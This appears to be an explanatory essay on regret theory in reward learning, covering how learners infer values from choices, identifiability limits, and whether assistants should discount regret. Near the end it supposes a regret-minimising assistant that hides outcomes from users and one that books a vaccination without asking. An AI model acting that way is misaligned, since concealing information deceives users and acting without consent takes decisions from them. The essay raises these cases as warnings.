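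Suppose Clara and Eva both turn down a sure 40 for a one-in-three chance of 100, knowing they will see the gamble's result either way. Clara values money at face value and gambles to avoid regret. Eva feels no regret, but each extra unit of money is worth slightly more to her than the last. Her utility for an amount x is proportional to x^1.25. If we scale it so that 100 has a utility of 100, a sure 40 is worth 31.8 to her and the gamble is worth 33.3.

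This choice cannot tell them apart, and finding the exact chance of 100 that each considers as good as a sure 40 hardly helps.

| | Clara | Eva |
|---|---|---|
| True value of a sure 40, from 0 to 100 | 40.0 | 31.8 |
| Chance of 100 that matches a sure 40 | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| Value a learner infers if it ignores regret | 32.3 | 31.8 |
| Value a learner infers if it assumes Clara's regret function | 40.0 | 39.7 |

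A learner that ignores regret misjudges Clara by nearly 8 points, which is about the same error it would make with Eva if it assumed regret.

Choices involving other sums of money provide a clue. Clara prefers a sure 60 to a two-in-three chance of 100, while Eva still takes the gamble. But someone with no regret and an S-shaped utility curve would make the same choices as Clara in every case of this kind, so the clue is useful only if the learner can rule out such a curve.

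A better test is to hide the gamble's result from anyone who takes the sure sum. Clara then switches to the sure 40, and would gamble only if the chance of winning were at least 77%. Eva keeps gambling, because what she will find out later does not change what money is worth to her.

### One model for values, regret and feedback

A learner could represent both women with a single formula. For each state, let d be the utility of A's outcome minus the utility of B's, and let p be the state's probability. Then

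P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·T)), where T = Σ p · Q(d),

and the regret function now depends on the feedback condition:

Q(d) = d + k(A) · R(d) − k(B) · R(−d).

Here R is regret or rejoicing. k(A) is 1 if someone who chooses A will learn what B would have paid, and 0 if not, and k(B) works the same way. If both are 1, the formula is the regret function from earlier sections. If both are 0, R drops out and the formula becomes the Boltzmann rule applied to expected utility. Values in between could describe people who vividly imagine a result they never see.

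With β = 0.1, the model predicts that Clara will take the sure 40 34% of the time when she always sees the gamble's result, and almost every time when taking the 40 hides it. It predicts that Eva will take the 40 46% of the time in both conditions. With enough choices from both conditions, a learner could search for the u, R and β that make the recorded choices most probable, just as it searches for scores under the Bradley-Terry rule.

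The formula requires information that records of choices often lack: what each option would have yielded in every state, how likely the person thought each state was, and what they expected to find out. For a commuter, that includes the traffic on a road he did not take.

No published study appears to have tested a correction based on regret theory in reward learning. The vaccination model in *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions* has separate parameters for the strength and curvature of regret, but it predicts behaviour from assumed values rather than inferring values from behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest that a version of their shortfall that includes luck might suit people who judge by results. That version compares the result with the best expected total, so someone who turned down a winning lottery ticket would still have a shortfall of zero. This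 makes it closer to disappointment than to regret.

### Fitting utility and regret together

The most direct approach is to fit the whole model to people's choices. Jiang and Wang (2018) fitted part of it in *A Human-Computer Interface Design for Quantitative Measure of Regret Theory*. They estimated a regret function and a function for how people weight probabilities, so that a robot could decide as a human worker would. In their example, a warehouse robot can either pick up an item itself, at the risk of dropping it, or call the worker at a fixed cost.

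Fourteen engineering students each answered 100 questions, and the researchers analysed the answers of 12 students. They used 80 answers to fit each student's model and the other 20, from ten questions asked twice, to test it. The models predicted 76.7% of the test answers on average, which is a good result given that the students gave the same answer twice only 71.7% of the time. When a student did give the same answer twice, the model predicted it about 92% of the time.

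But the regret function in these models takes differences in money, not utility. If a student's utility for money was curved, Q included that curvature along with any regret. Eva would appear to have a curved Q although she feels no regret. The models predict choices well, but they do not show what the students valued.

In *Respect Your Emotion*, Jiang and Wang (2019) then gave one student's fitted model to ten simulated robots that searched 1,000 cells for hidden objects. When the robots' sensors were fairly accurate and human help had a low cost, more of them asked for help than when they compared only expected costs. The researchers kept the regret in the model because they wanted the robots to manage the search as their operator would, but a learner designed to infer the operator's values would have to remove it.

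Fitting u and Q separately needs more varied evidence, because a flexible utility curve can account for much of what Q explains, and extra attention to large gaps can account for all of it when people see every result.

A developer might prefer to let the learner discover people's biases on its own. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using demonstrations from several similar tasks. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, summarise the result as showing that this was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. The improvement over the Boltzmann rule was very small, which Shah and colleagues attributed to the brittleness of their deep-learning model.

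### Models that allow cycles

A reward learner could also use a model that allows cyclic preferences, such as the 2026 intransitive Bradley-Terry model. It could learn totals like Clara's T without assuming regret theory, then split each total into a score difference and a cyclic remainder.

The remainder might absorb the regret and leave the values in the scores. With three options, the remainder is the average of the three totals around the loop. In the earlier example where every payoff of A goes up by 2, A is worth 22 to Clara and B and C are each worth 20. Her totals are 13.9 for A over B, 6.7 for B over C and −0.8 for C over A. Subtracting their average, 6.6, leaves A 7.3 above B and B only 0.1 above C, which removes nearly all of the false preference for B over C.

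The split does not separate regret from values in general. Suppose Clara compares a sure 40, a sure 33.3 and a one-in-three chance of 100, and always sees the gamble's result. The gamble is worth exactly as much to her as the sure 33.3 and less than the sure 40, but she ranks the gamble first, the 40 second and the 33.3 third. After the split, the gamble's score is about 25 above that of the sure 40. The remainder captures only the cyclic part of regret, and here much of the regret consistently favours the gamble, so it stays in the scores.

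### What a wrong human model costs

No model of regret will be exactly right, so a developer needs to know how much a partly wrong one would help or harm. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this question for eight other departures from optimal behaviour, including noise, optimism, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness. They used simulated people because a real person's true reward function is unknown, so nobody can check a learner's inferences against it.

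When people had other biases, a learner that assumed the Boltzmann rule could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann rule.

A learner with a correct model of how a person chooses could learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward they had, so the learner found out almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the learner gained about half of the information it needed to identify their reward.

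The eight simulated biases did not include regret. Loss aversion, probably the closest of these to regret, was the only one that never made behaviour more informative than rational behaviour in the first set of simulations. The finding that a rough model is often good enough also assumes that the learner models the right kind of bias. In the experiments on paired lotteries, more people leaned away from the choice that regret theory predicts than towards it, so a learner that assumes a convex Q might model the wrong kind of bias for many of them.

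Ghosal and colleagues followed this work in 2023 with a less ambitious remedy. They gave people a known reward function, asked them to act on it, and used the results to set β. In simulations, this improved the learner's later inferences even when people had biases that its model left out. Ben, however, takes the worse option by his real values more than half the time, so his best-fitting β is zero. The learner would avoid the false score of −2 but learn nothing from his journeys.

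The same calibration could in principle measure regret. If the researcher sets the value of every outcome, u is known, and a suitable set of choices could reveal the shape of Q. But people may feel little regret about missing out on points that someone has told them to want.

Hong and colleagues asked how the error in the inferred reward depends on the error in the human model. They proved that for any task with a continuous range of actions, a model can be almost right in every situation and still lead to a wildly wrong reward. The proof relies on a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the learner happens to record, which is unlikely in practice. If choice probabilities respond to the reward in a well-behaved way, a condition called strong log-concavity, they showed that

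expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's. The number c is larger when the reward affects those probabilities more strongly. Under this condition, improving the human model proportionally lowers the limit on the error.

They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The learner inferred the pad's position more accurately as the researchers moved its model of the player from near-optimal play towards an imitation of these people.

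Ben's case shows how weak the guarantee can be. The Boltzmann model with his true values predicts that he will drive on 57% of days, but he drives on 45%. The divergence between the predicted and actual behaviour is only 0.03. But for jam scores between −2 and 3, the multiplier 2/c is about 820, so the formula allows an error of just over five points. The learner's actual error is five. Jams happen on one day in ten, so the score of a jam has little effect on how often Ben drives, and the learner must change that score a lot to explain a small change in behaviour. Regret is likely to cause this problem often, because a convex Q gives the most weight to rare, large misses.

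Regret-averse people can also violate the condition. Hong and colleagues explain that as the reward for something rises, an option that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. Clara, for example, is choosing between two lotteries that each pay 10, 20 or 30, paired so that one has a single large lead over the other. If the value of the middle prize rises gradually from 10 to 30, she is indifferent at both ends of that range, but in between she prefers the lottery with the large lead. The other lottery therefore becomes less attractive and then more attractive again. A learner that used her regret function would have the right model, but this proof would not guarantee that it could tolerate small errors in that model.

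### Designing questions that separate the explanations

A developer can ask questions to which regret and rival explanations predict different answers, rather than rely on whatever choices people happen to make. For example, the developer can hide the gamble's result, or change which outcomes of two lotteries occur together while keeping each lottery's odds the same. The table shows how different people should respond if every display has the same number of columns, which keeps split events from having an effect.

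| What influences the person | Pairing the outcomes differently | Hiding the gamble's result if they take the sure sum |
|---|---|---|
| Regret with a convex Q (Clara) | changes the choice | favours the sure sum |
| Regret in proportion to the amount missed | no effect | favours the sure sum |
| Curved utility (Eva) | no effect | no effect |
| Extra attention to large gaps | changes the choice | no effect |
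| Curiosity about the gamble | no effect | favours the gamble |

Together, the two questions distinguish all five, although mixtures are harder to identify. Someone who is both curious and regret-averse might not respond to the hidden result, because the two effects could cancel out. And if Ritov was right that people compare options state by state mainly when they expect to see both results, someone who feels no regret could give the same answers as Clara.

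*From Observation to Intervention* (October 2026), a theoretical paper, supports the general strategy. It considers people with confirmation bias, who distort new evidence to fit what they already believe. It shows that for one class of fixed biases, observation alone cannot distinguish a biased user from an unbiased one in a different environment. For biases that depend on the user's beliefs, a series of interventions with zero reward makes the distinction possible. The proof does not cover regret, which can affect people whose beliefs are accurate, but hiding a gamble's result plays a similar role to these interventions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses the separate problem of people who are still learning.

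Varying the feedback would not expose Ben's regret about driving into a jam, because he will know how the train would have been however little he hears about the traffic. The learner can instead use his choices between certain outcomes. Because Q always increases and Q(0) is zero, regret theory predicts that someone choosing between two certain outcomes will usually take the one with the higher u, whatever the shape of Q. Ben's choice of a certain jam over a cancelled trip, described earlier, would rule out a score of −2. The same method would not separate Clara from Eva, who both prefer more money to less, because it reveals the order of someone's values but not the distances between them. To measure those distances, a researcher would need something like the trade-off method.

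Another obstacle is the number of choices a learner would need from each person. It would need about 160 choices between such lotteries to have an 80% chance of detecting a lean as large as the average in Loewenfeld and Zheng's second online experiment. Asking many people a few questions each demands less of each person, but it yields an average Q that may fit few of them.

Developers who learn from existing records can only compare groups that happened to get different feedback, as in the two Dutch lotteries, and those groups may also differ in their values.

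### Asking people about regret

A learner could use ratings of how outcomes feel instead of choices. After the gamble, a researcher could ask Clara how good it feels to have 40 when she has just learned that she would have won 100, and ask again on a day when someone just gives her 40. If her ratings followed the model, they would be −320 and 40. The second rating would measure her choiceless utility directly, and the difference between the two would be her regret.

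This method requires people to use the rating scale consistently and to give their feelings the same weight in a rating as in a choice. It also measures experienced regret, whereas measuring anticipated regret requires asking people in advance. *Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior* (Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey, 2016) recommends questions that name a specific bad outcome and ask only about regret. In one example, a woman imagines an abnormal smear test that a vaccine might have prevented, and says how much she would regret not having had the vaccine.

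A meta-analysis of 81 studies, covering 45,618 people, measured how closely people's answers about anticipated regret were related to their health decisions. Anticipated regret had a correlation of 0.50 with what people intended to do and 0.29 with what they did. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) People who expected to regret not acting were more likely to act, and those who expected to regret acting were less likely to. Regret predicted intentions much better than how likely or serious people thought the illness was, or how much they worried about it. It was not clearly better than perceived likelihood at predicting behaviour.

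Like the earlier finding on vaccination, these results do not show that regret is a separate motive, because regret rises with the stakes. Suppose two parents have Clara's regret formula, and an avoidable illness is 10 points worse than good health for one and 20 points worse for the other. They would report 10 and 40 points of regret. A learner that treated reported regret purely as a bias would apply the larger correction to the parent who cares more about the illness.

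Most of the studies were correlational, so they cannot show whether regret distorted people's decisions or reflected what they valued. Brewer and colleagues also left out decisions they regarded as matters of individual preference, such as cosmetic surgery and organ donation. They studied cases in which doctors broadly agree on what people should do, and in those cases the choice that avoids regret is usually also the healthier one. In addition, 70 of the 128 results came from questionnaires that mixed regret with other negative feelings, such as guilt and anxiety.

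Asking people about regret may also change what they do. *Anticipated regret to increase uptake of colorectal cancer screening in Scotland (ARTICS)*, the protocol for a clinical trial, describes an earlier study by Sandberg and Conner, who invited three groups of women for cervical screening.

| What the women received | Attendance, whole group | Attendance, women who returned the questionnaire |
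|---|---|---|
| Invitation only | 21% | |
| Invitation and a questionnaire about their attitudes | 26% | 44% |
| The same, with two questions about regret | 26% | 65% |

Across the whole groups, adding the regret questions made no difference to attendance. The large effect suggested by the last column may arise because women who return a questionnaire are already keener on screening. It is safer to conclude that sending any questionnaire may raise attendance a little. That would still be a problem for a learner, because measuring people's motives could change the behaviour it is trying to explain.

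### Behaviour cannot say which part is value

Even if all this worked and a learner could predict Clara's choices in every feedback condition, its predictions would not show whether to count her regret among her values. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour.

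Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway. All of these descriptions therefore fit Clara equally well, and an observer who assumes nothing about the planner can learn nothing about the reward.

| What Clara wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| money | she gives extra weight to large missed opportunities |
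| money, and not to miss large opportunities | perfectly rationally |
| to make exactly the choices that she makes | perfectly rationally |
| nothing | by fixed habit |
| to lose money and miss large opportunities | she always picks what is worst for her |

Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that preferring simpler descriptions does not help. A program that reproduces Clara's behaviour needs only a few more lines to present that behaviour as her goal, or as a habit with no goal. The last description reverses both the reward and the planner of the first or second, so it is about as simple as the one it reverses.

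These results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that sensible descriptions of people are more complex than the absurd ones.

A developer can dismiss the last three descriptions as silly, as anyone who accepts regret theory already has. The first two are harder to choose between, because they use the same formula for Clara's experience, u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y)). They differ in whether R is a bias, in which case she values x, or a value, in which case she values x together with the forgone y. Both predict the same choice every time, so no new feedback condition or pairing of outcomes can favour one over the other.

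Asking people which of their choices are rational is also not enough to separate regret from values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 1974 work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, one of the patterns that regret theory explains. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might reveal more. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and be relying on her cards, or want Bob to win and be relying on his confidence. An observer could tell which from her reasoning if they knew what each step meant. Brewer and colleagues mention brain-imaging studies that link anticipated regret to activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala. Such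 evidence might distinguish Clara from someone who merely pays attention to large gaps, but it would not show whether a feeling that influences her choices is also something she values.

### Regret as evidence of what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about values or rationality that it cannot derive from behaviour. In a blog post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers using regret as one. Under this proposal, a person's feelings and expressions of regret carry information about their true reward, so regret helps a learner infer their values rather than confounding the inference.

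His example is someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Without further assumptions, the person might prefer the iPhone and enjoy lying about it. If the learner assumes that complaints are sincere, it can infer that the person prefers the sword. It still cannot infer that the person is rational, because they might have wanted to lie and failed. But if they also repeatedly try to get the sword, rationality becomes the simpler explanation.

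The person in this example had no choice to make, so the feeling is disappointment in the terms used earlier. This helps when measuring choiceless utility, because no rejected option affects the answer. When people do choose, their regret is a better guide to which outcome they preferred than to how strongly they preferred it. A learner that treated the strength of Clara's regret as a direct measure of value would infer that missing out by 60 mattered 36 times as much to her as missing out by 10, when the larger sum is worth only six times as much.

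Armstrong had doubts about the proposal because what people say depends on who is listening. Someone may praise an unwanted present, for example, because the relative who gave it is in the room. A learner would need detailed rules about when to believe what people say, and with enough rules it could again explain away almost any statement. He suggested asking people whether regret in a given situation is likely to be genuine, or looking for signs of regret in the brain and body. A reader of the post added that some people might regret every choice they make, in which case their regret would reveal nothing about their preferences.

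He also warned that this assumption, without others to balance it, could produce a system that simply minimises regret. The easiest way for such a system to help Clara might be to make sure she never finds out what she missed.

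## Should regret be removed from the inferred values?

A system that hid results from Clara to spare her regret would put that one feeling above everything else she cares about. A developer might go to the opposite extreme and remove regret from the inferred values altogether. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Anticipated regret influenced the person's choice.
2. Regret is no part of what the person values.
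3. A system that acts for someone should serve only what that person values.

If all three premises are true, an assistant acting for Clara should take a sure 40 over a one-in-three chance of 100, even though she would gamble if she were choosing for herself and expected to see the result. Her behaviour is equally consistent with the second premise being true or false, so the argument needs other support for that premise.

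### Did regret influence the choice?

The first premise is about a particular person's choice, and a learner can easily get it wrong. If the choice came from curiosity or extra attention to large gaps rather than from regret aversion, correcting for regret would make the inferred values less accurate.

Even when regret influences a decision, it can push people in opposite directions. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, studied how students and other adults decide about vaccines. People's intentions depended on how much they expected to regret each choice if it turned out badly. Avoiding regret led some to favour vaccination and others to oppose it. A learner that assumed regret always discourages vaccination would therefore be wrong about the people who favoured it. It would need evidence about each person, which is hard to get.

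### Two meanings of "value"

Whether the second premise is true depends on what "value" means. If it means choiceless utility, the premise is true by definition, because choiceless utility leaves out regret. But then the third premise is doubtful, because people care about more than the choiceless utility of what they end up with. For example, Erna, the dinner guest who declined the last apple out of politeness, would not be grateful to an assistant that ignored her manners and gave her the apple.

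If "value" instead covers everything a person cares about, the third premise is more plausible. But someone then has to show that regret is not one of those things.

Bleichrodt and colleagues call regret the irrational part of preference and do not consider regret theory a guide to good decisions. An adviser who leaves such a bias in a client's measured utilities will build it into the advice. They acknowledge that economists disagree on this point, but argue that measuring regret is useful either way, because someone who thinks regret should count also needs to know how large it is.

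One reason for calling regret irrational is that it can produce preference cycles, which would let a trader charge Clara for a series of swaps that leaves her with what she started with. Bleichrodt and colleagues list Loomes and Sugden, Bell, Anand and Fishburn among those who nevertheless defend regret theory and intransitive choice as reasonable. Loomes and Sugden argued in 1982 that if people do feel regret and rejoicing, it is not irrational to take those feelings into account. Having A after turning down B is then a different experience from having A after turning down C, so someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has not contradicted themselves.

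Cyclic choices can make sense in a contest. Suppose two players each hold one of the three lotteries from Clara's cycle, which pay 10, 20 and 30 in different states, and the higher payoff wins a prize. B beats A in two of the three states, C beats B in two, and A beats C in two, so a player should pick B against A, C against B and A against C. These choices are reasonable because the value of each lottery depends on what the other player holds, just as it depends on the rejected option for someone who feels regret.

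The trader's scheme also works only if Clara treats each swap as a fresh choice between two options. If she remembers that she could have had any of the three lotteries, she has no reason to pay for a swap. Each lottery has the same odds and the same gaps from the other two, so switching would not reduce her regret.

This is a good answer to the charge that regret-averse people must be making a mistake, but it leaves open whether the regret Clara avoids is worth what she gives up. Bell's decision-makers give up money to avoid regret, which can be worthwhile, but only if they would otherwise have felt that regret.

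### How well people predict their regret

Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004), in *Looking forward to looking backward*, concluded that people may be paying for "emotional insurance that they do not actually need". In their first study, students played a game based on the television show *The Price Is Right*. They arranged household products by price in two ways, then chose the arrangement they thought more likely to be correct. A correct choice would win a $40 shirt.

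Some students predicted how much regret they would feel if their rejected arrangement turned out to be correct, or if both were wrong. Others received one of these results and rated their regret three minutes later. The first result directly tests regret over a forgone outcome, because those students would have won by choosing differently. The students making predictions expected it to cause much more regret than having both arrangements wrong, and they overestimated the difference. In three further studies, subway riders similarly overestimated how much worse narrowly missing a train would feel than missing it by a wide margin.

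Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, suspected that a consolation prize had made losing the original game feel less bad. Losers had received a sticker worth about $1, so they could tell themselves they had at least won something. The new experiment offered $10 for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one, and students rated their regret immediately by marking a 225-millimetre line.

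| Result of the game | Regret when students imagined it | Regret when it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected arrangement was correct | 104 mm | 146 mm |
| Both arrangements were wrong | 69 mm | 66 mm |

This time students underestimated how much they would regret rejecting the correct arrangement. The students who imagined losing knew that no money was at stake, which might have made their predictions too low. But another group, who played as real contestants until they made their predictions, expected even less regret, at 87 mm.

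The students then played a card game in which they could stop or risk their winnings for another dollar. Among those who had just learned that their rejected arrangement was correct, 78% stopped, compared with 33% of those who had only imagined it. Regret therefore seems to have affected what the students did as well as what they reported.

The main weakness is that many students did not believe what the experimenters told them. Fernandez-Duque and Landers excluded 12 of the 30 students who had heard that their rejected arrangement was correct, and those 12 had reported less regret. Including them would lower the average from 146 mm to about 125 mm, which is still above the prediction.

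Other results are mixed too. In *Predicting with your head, not your heart* (Buchanan, Buchanan and Kadey, 2019), students lost a game in which they guessed which door hid a prize. They had predicted an average regret of 4.22 on a seven-point scale and reported 4.01 afterwards, a small overestimate. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, Sevdalis and Harvey (2007) found that people overestimated their regret after a failed negotiation, but that students whose marks were better than expected had slightly underestimated theirs. Sevdalis and Harvey advise people to discount the regret they anticipate, which fits the negotiation study better than the study of marks.

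These experiments involved small prizes, negotiations and course marks, so they provide little evidence about regret over a house or an operation. They do show that predictions of regret can be too high or too low, which supports adjusting the size of anticipated regret rather than setting it to zero.

Expecting too much regret may also harm people before anything goes wrong. Buchanan and colleagues found that students who predicted more regret had lower well-being, even after allowing for the regret they later felt. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may simply expect more regret. But if expecting regret does make people unhappy, an assistant that considered only the regret they later feel would miss part of the harm.

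### Is there a set of purer preferences to recover?

Removing regret assumes that a better set of preferences lies underneath. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject this assumption. They argue that behavioural economists often picture a person as a rational agent inside a shell of psychological errors, and then try to work out what the inner agent would choose. Sugden co-invented regret theory. Among other works, they criticise an earlier paper that Bleichrodt co-wrote on correcting utilities for bias.

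Their example is a cafeteria customer who takes whichever dessert is at the front of the display, cake or fruit. Even with perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, he might still want whichever looked more tempting that day. His preference changes without any error of reasoning, so correcting errors would not reveal which dessert he "really" prefers.

The same is true of Clara. She knows every payoff and probability and calculates correctly, so a perfectly rational Clara with the same feelings would still gamble. A developer would have to change her feelings as well as her reasoning to get a Clara who takes the sure 40.

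A supporter of removal can reply that choiceless utility does not require an inner agent, because a researcher could ask Clara how good it feels to be given 40. But her answer would describe a day when she made no choice, and the supporter still has to explain why it should apply to days when she did.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009) start from people's choices, including inconsistent ones, rather than asking what people really want. They call X better than Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available. An analyst may first discard choices that there is independent reason to discount. For example, an American visitor to London may look left, see no traffic and step in front of a car coming from the right. The analyst can discard this choice because the visitor didn't know about the car and so wasn't choosing to be hit.

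The table shows how their test applies to Clara's choice between a sure 40 and a chance of 100, assuming that whether she sees the gamble's result is only a circumstance of the choice.

| Chance of winning 100 | Her choice if she always sees the result | Her choice if taking the 40 hides the result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 32% | sure 40 | sure 40 | the 40 is better |
| between 32% and 77% | gamble | sure 40 | none |
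| above 77% | gamble | gamble | the gamble is better |

The test is inconclusive for the one-in-three gamble. It can also break her preference cycle. If she chose A from all three lotteries, C would no longer count as better than A, because she could have chosen C.

To get a verdict in the middle row, an analyst would have to discard one of the two sets of choices. An analyst who already regards regret as a bias would discard the choices made when the person expected to see the result. One who regards regret as a real cost would deny that the two sets conflict, because having 40 and watching the gamble win is a different outcome from having 40 and hearing nothing. Either way, the analyst has to decide how to treat regret before using the method.

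Under Bernheim and Rangel's approach, an analyst could still discount some choices driven by expected regret without claiming that regret is irrational. If Clara gambles because she expects far more regret than she would feel, her choice rests on a factual mistake, like the visitor's.

### Counting the regret that will occur

As a compromise between removing regret and keeping it, a developer could count only as much regret as the person is likely to feel. Suppose Clara always sees the result and will feel only 40% of the regret she expects. The sure 40 is worth an average of −8 to her and the gamble −9.3, so she would be better off with the 40. The two options are equal if she feels exactly half the regret she expects, and the gamble is still better if she feels all of it.

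An assistant following this approach would therefore sometimes agree with Clara's choice and sometimes override it. It would need to predict how much regret she will feel, which depends first on what she will learn. For example, if she won't learn the gamble's result after taking the 40, the assistant should take the 40.

However, hiding a result may not always prevent regret. *New psychology research uncovers a “hidden source” of regret* (Sanchez, 2022) describes research in which seeing the forgone alternative could reduce regret, compared with leaving it uncertain or unknown, possibly because people imagine the alternative as better than it was. If Clara took the 40, heard nothing and convinced herself that the gamble had won, she would feel 360 points of regret. If she always saw the result, she would feel an average of 120, because two times in three she would learn that the gamble had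 lost and feel no regret.

Regret may also depend on who made the choice and how, since many people blame themselves more for harm they caused than for harm they failed to prevent. Clara's formula includes only the size of the loss, so it would leave out who made the choice and how, which is what matters in some of the most serious decisions people make.

### A parent who declines a vaccine

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine having a one-year-old child in a state where flu kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. People gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would vaccinate their own child, and the highest at which they would support a law requiring vaccination. Someone who cared only about the child's chance of survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000.

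| How a vaccinated child might die | Highest acceptable rate, own child | Highest acceptable rate, law |
|---|---|---|
| side effects of the vaccine | 5.5 in 10,000 | 5.8 in 10,000 |
| flu caused by the vaccine | 5.2 in 10,000 | 5.5 in 10,000 |
| flu that the vaccine failed to prevent | 7.1 in 10,000 | 6.8 in 10,000 |

These are averages from only 20 people. In both of the last two rows the child dies of flu, but people accepted more deaths when the vaccine had failed to prevent the flu than when the vaccine had caused it. Ritov and Baron attribute the reluctance to omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to equal or smaller harm from acting.

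Connolly and Reb dispute this. In their study of 103 students and 192 other adults, a clear majority chose to vaccinate when the two risks were balanced, and few people in follow-up studies mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* gives the idea some support by linking parents' reluctance to vaccinate with the blame they expect for side effects. A parent who refuses to vaccinate for fear of having caused harm may not be typical, but is realistic enough to be a useful test case.

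Suppose the vaccine kills 6 in 10,000 children and a parent declines it. Regret theory in its usual form cannot explain this. Whether the child dies from the vaccine or from flu, the forgone outcome is almost certainly a living child. The gap in choiceless utility is therefore the same, and both deaths have the same weight, Q(d), in the parent's choice. The total for vaccinating is proportional to 10·Q(d) − 6·Q(d), which is positive for any regret function. The parent must expect to feel worse about a death they caused than about one they failed to prevent, and a learner that corrected only for the curvature of Q would leave the refusal unexplained.

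An assistant that removed regret would compare 6 deaths with 10 and recommend the vaccine. One that treated the parent's whole choice as evidence of their values would infer that a death from the vaccine is at least 1.67 times as bad to them as a death from flu, and recommend refusing the vaccine. If a million parents followed that advice, about 400 more children would die.

Counting regret at its likely size requires estimates for both kinds of death. Suppose the loss of the child counts for 100 points, and the parent's regret adds r points if the vaccine caused the death and f points if flu did. Refusing is better only if

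10 · (100 + f) < 6 · (100 + r).

A parent who imagines feeling no regret over a death from flu (f = 0) would refuse if r were more than 67. But if f is half of r, r would have to exceed 400, four times the loss of the child itself. If f is at least 60% of r, no amount of regret could justify refusing.

The parent's regret over a death from flu is unlikely to be zero. In *Testing autonomous motivation as a mechanism of anticipated regret intervention techniques*, 92% of participants asked to describe their feelings about going without the seasonal flu vaccine reported some regret. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, revisited the finding that recent regrets tend to be about things people did, while older ones tend to be about things they failed to do. If that applies to a child's death, a parent who thinks mainly about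 the first few weeks may underestimate f. But people's recent and older regrets are usually about different events, so the pattern does not show how one regret changes over time.

A deeper objection to letting the parent's regret decide is that the child is the one who would die. Ritov and Baron call it "a kind of selfishness" to justify the more dangerous option by the decision-maker's feelings. This is an objection to the third premise, because a system that serves only one person's values can harm someone else, whether or not regret is among those values.

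Ritov and Baron also point out that the regret might not be inevitable. A parent who came to see the two deaths as equally bad might no longer expect to feel worse about causing one. They argue for that view by asking what the children would want. Each child is less likely to die with the vaccine, so each would prefer to have it.

Some parents may not be persuaded, because they believe that causing a death is morally worse than allowing one. People's answers about the law did not differ significantly from their answers about their own child, which suggests that more than personal dread was involved. A learner that treated a moral conviction as a feeling and subtracted it would misunderstand the parent. An assistant could reasonably challenge the conviction with the survival figures, but it would be arguing with the parent's values and should not present this as a correction for regret.

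### When an assistant makes the choice

If Clara lets an assistant choose and feels no regret about its decisions, choiceless utility describes her experience exactly. The assistant should then take the sure 40, and even people who think regret is a real harm can agree, because she feels none. In this case, we can justify removing regret without claiming that it is irrational.

Delegating may not eliminate regret, though. Clara decided to rely on the assistant, and she may wish she hadn't. Fernandez-Duque and Landers cite research in which people underestimated how much they would regret following bad advice and overestimated how much they would regret refusing good advice. If the same is true of AI assistants, people will mind an assistant's failures more than they expect to. Clara's assistant should take the 40 only if delegating reduces her regret to less than half of what her formula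 predicts.

Clara's regret could also affect the assistant through her feedback. Like the recipients in Loewenfeld's experiment, she may reward choices for turning out well. If she rates the assistant after seeing each result, she may give it a very low score when it takes the 40 and the gamble wins. A developer who trained the assistant on those ratings could teach it to gamble, even after removing regret from the values it inferred from her choices. Ratings she gave before seeing the result would be less likely to have this effect.

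A learner should also be careful about transferring preferences between roles. Ritov and Baron cite earlier work in which people in positions of responsibility favoured action, the opposite of omission bias. A doctor's decisions for patients might therefore be a poor guide to what the same doctor would want as a patient.

If an assistant recommended the vaccination, a death from side effects might feel less like something the parent had caused. That could reduce the regret that discourages the safer choice. Booking the vaccination without asking would reduce it further, but would also take away a decision that belongs to the parent. Understanding the parent's values well does not give the assistant the authority to act on them.

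An assistant that counts only the regret that will occur may also be able to improve its results easily by controlling what people find out. If Clara takes the sure 40, hiding the gamble's result gains her an average of 120 points, far more than the assistant could gain by choosing well between the two options. The warning in *Normative assumptions* about a system that minimises only regret applies here too, even though this assistant also counts things other than regret.

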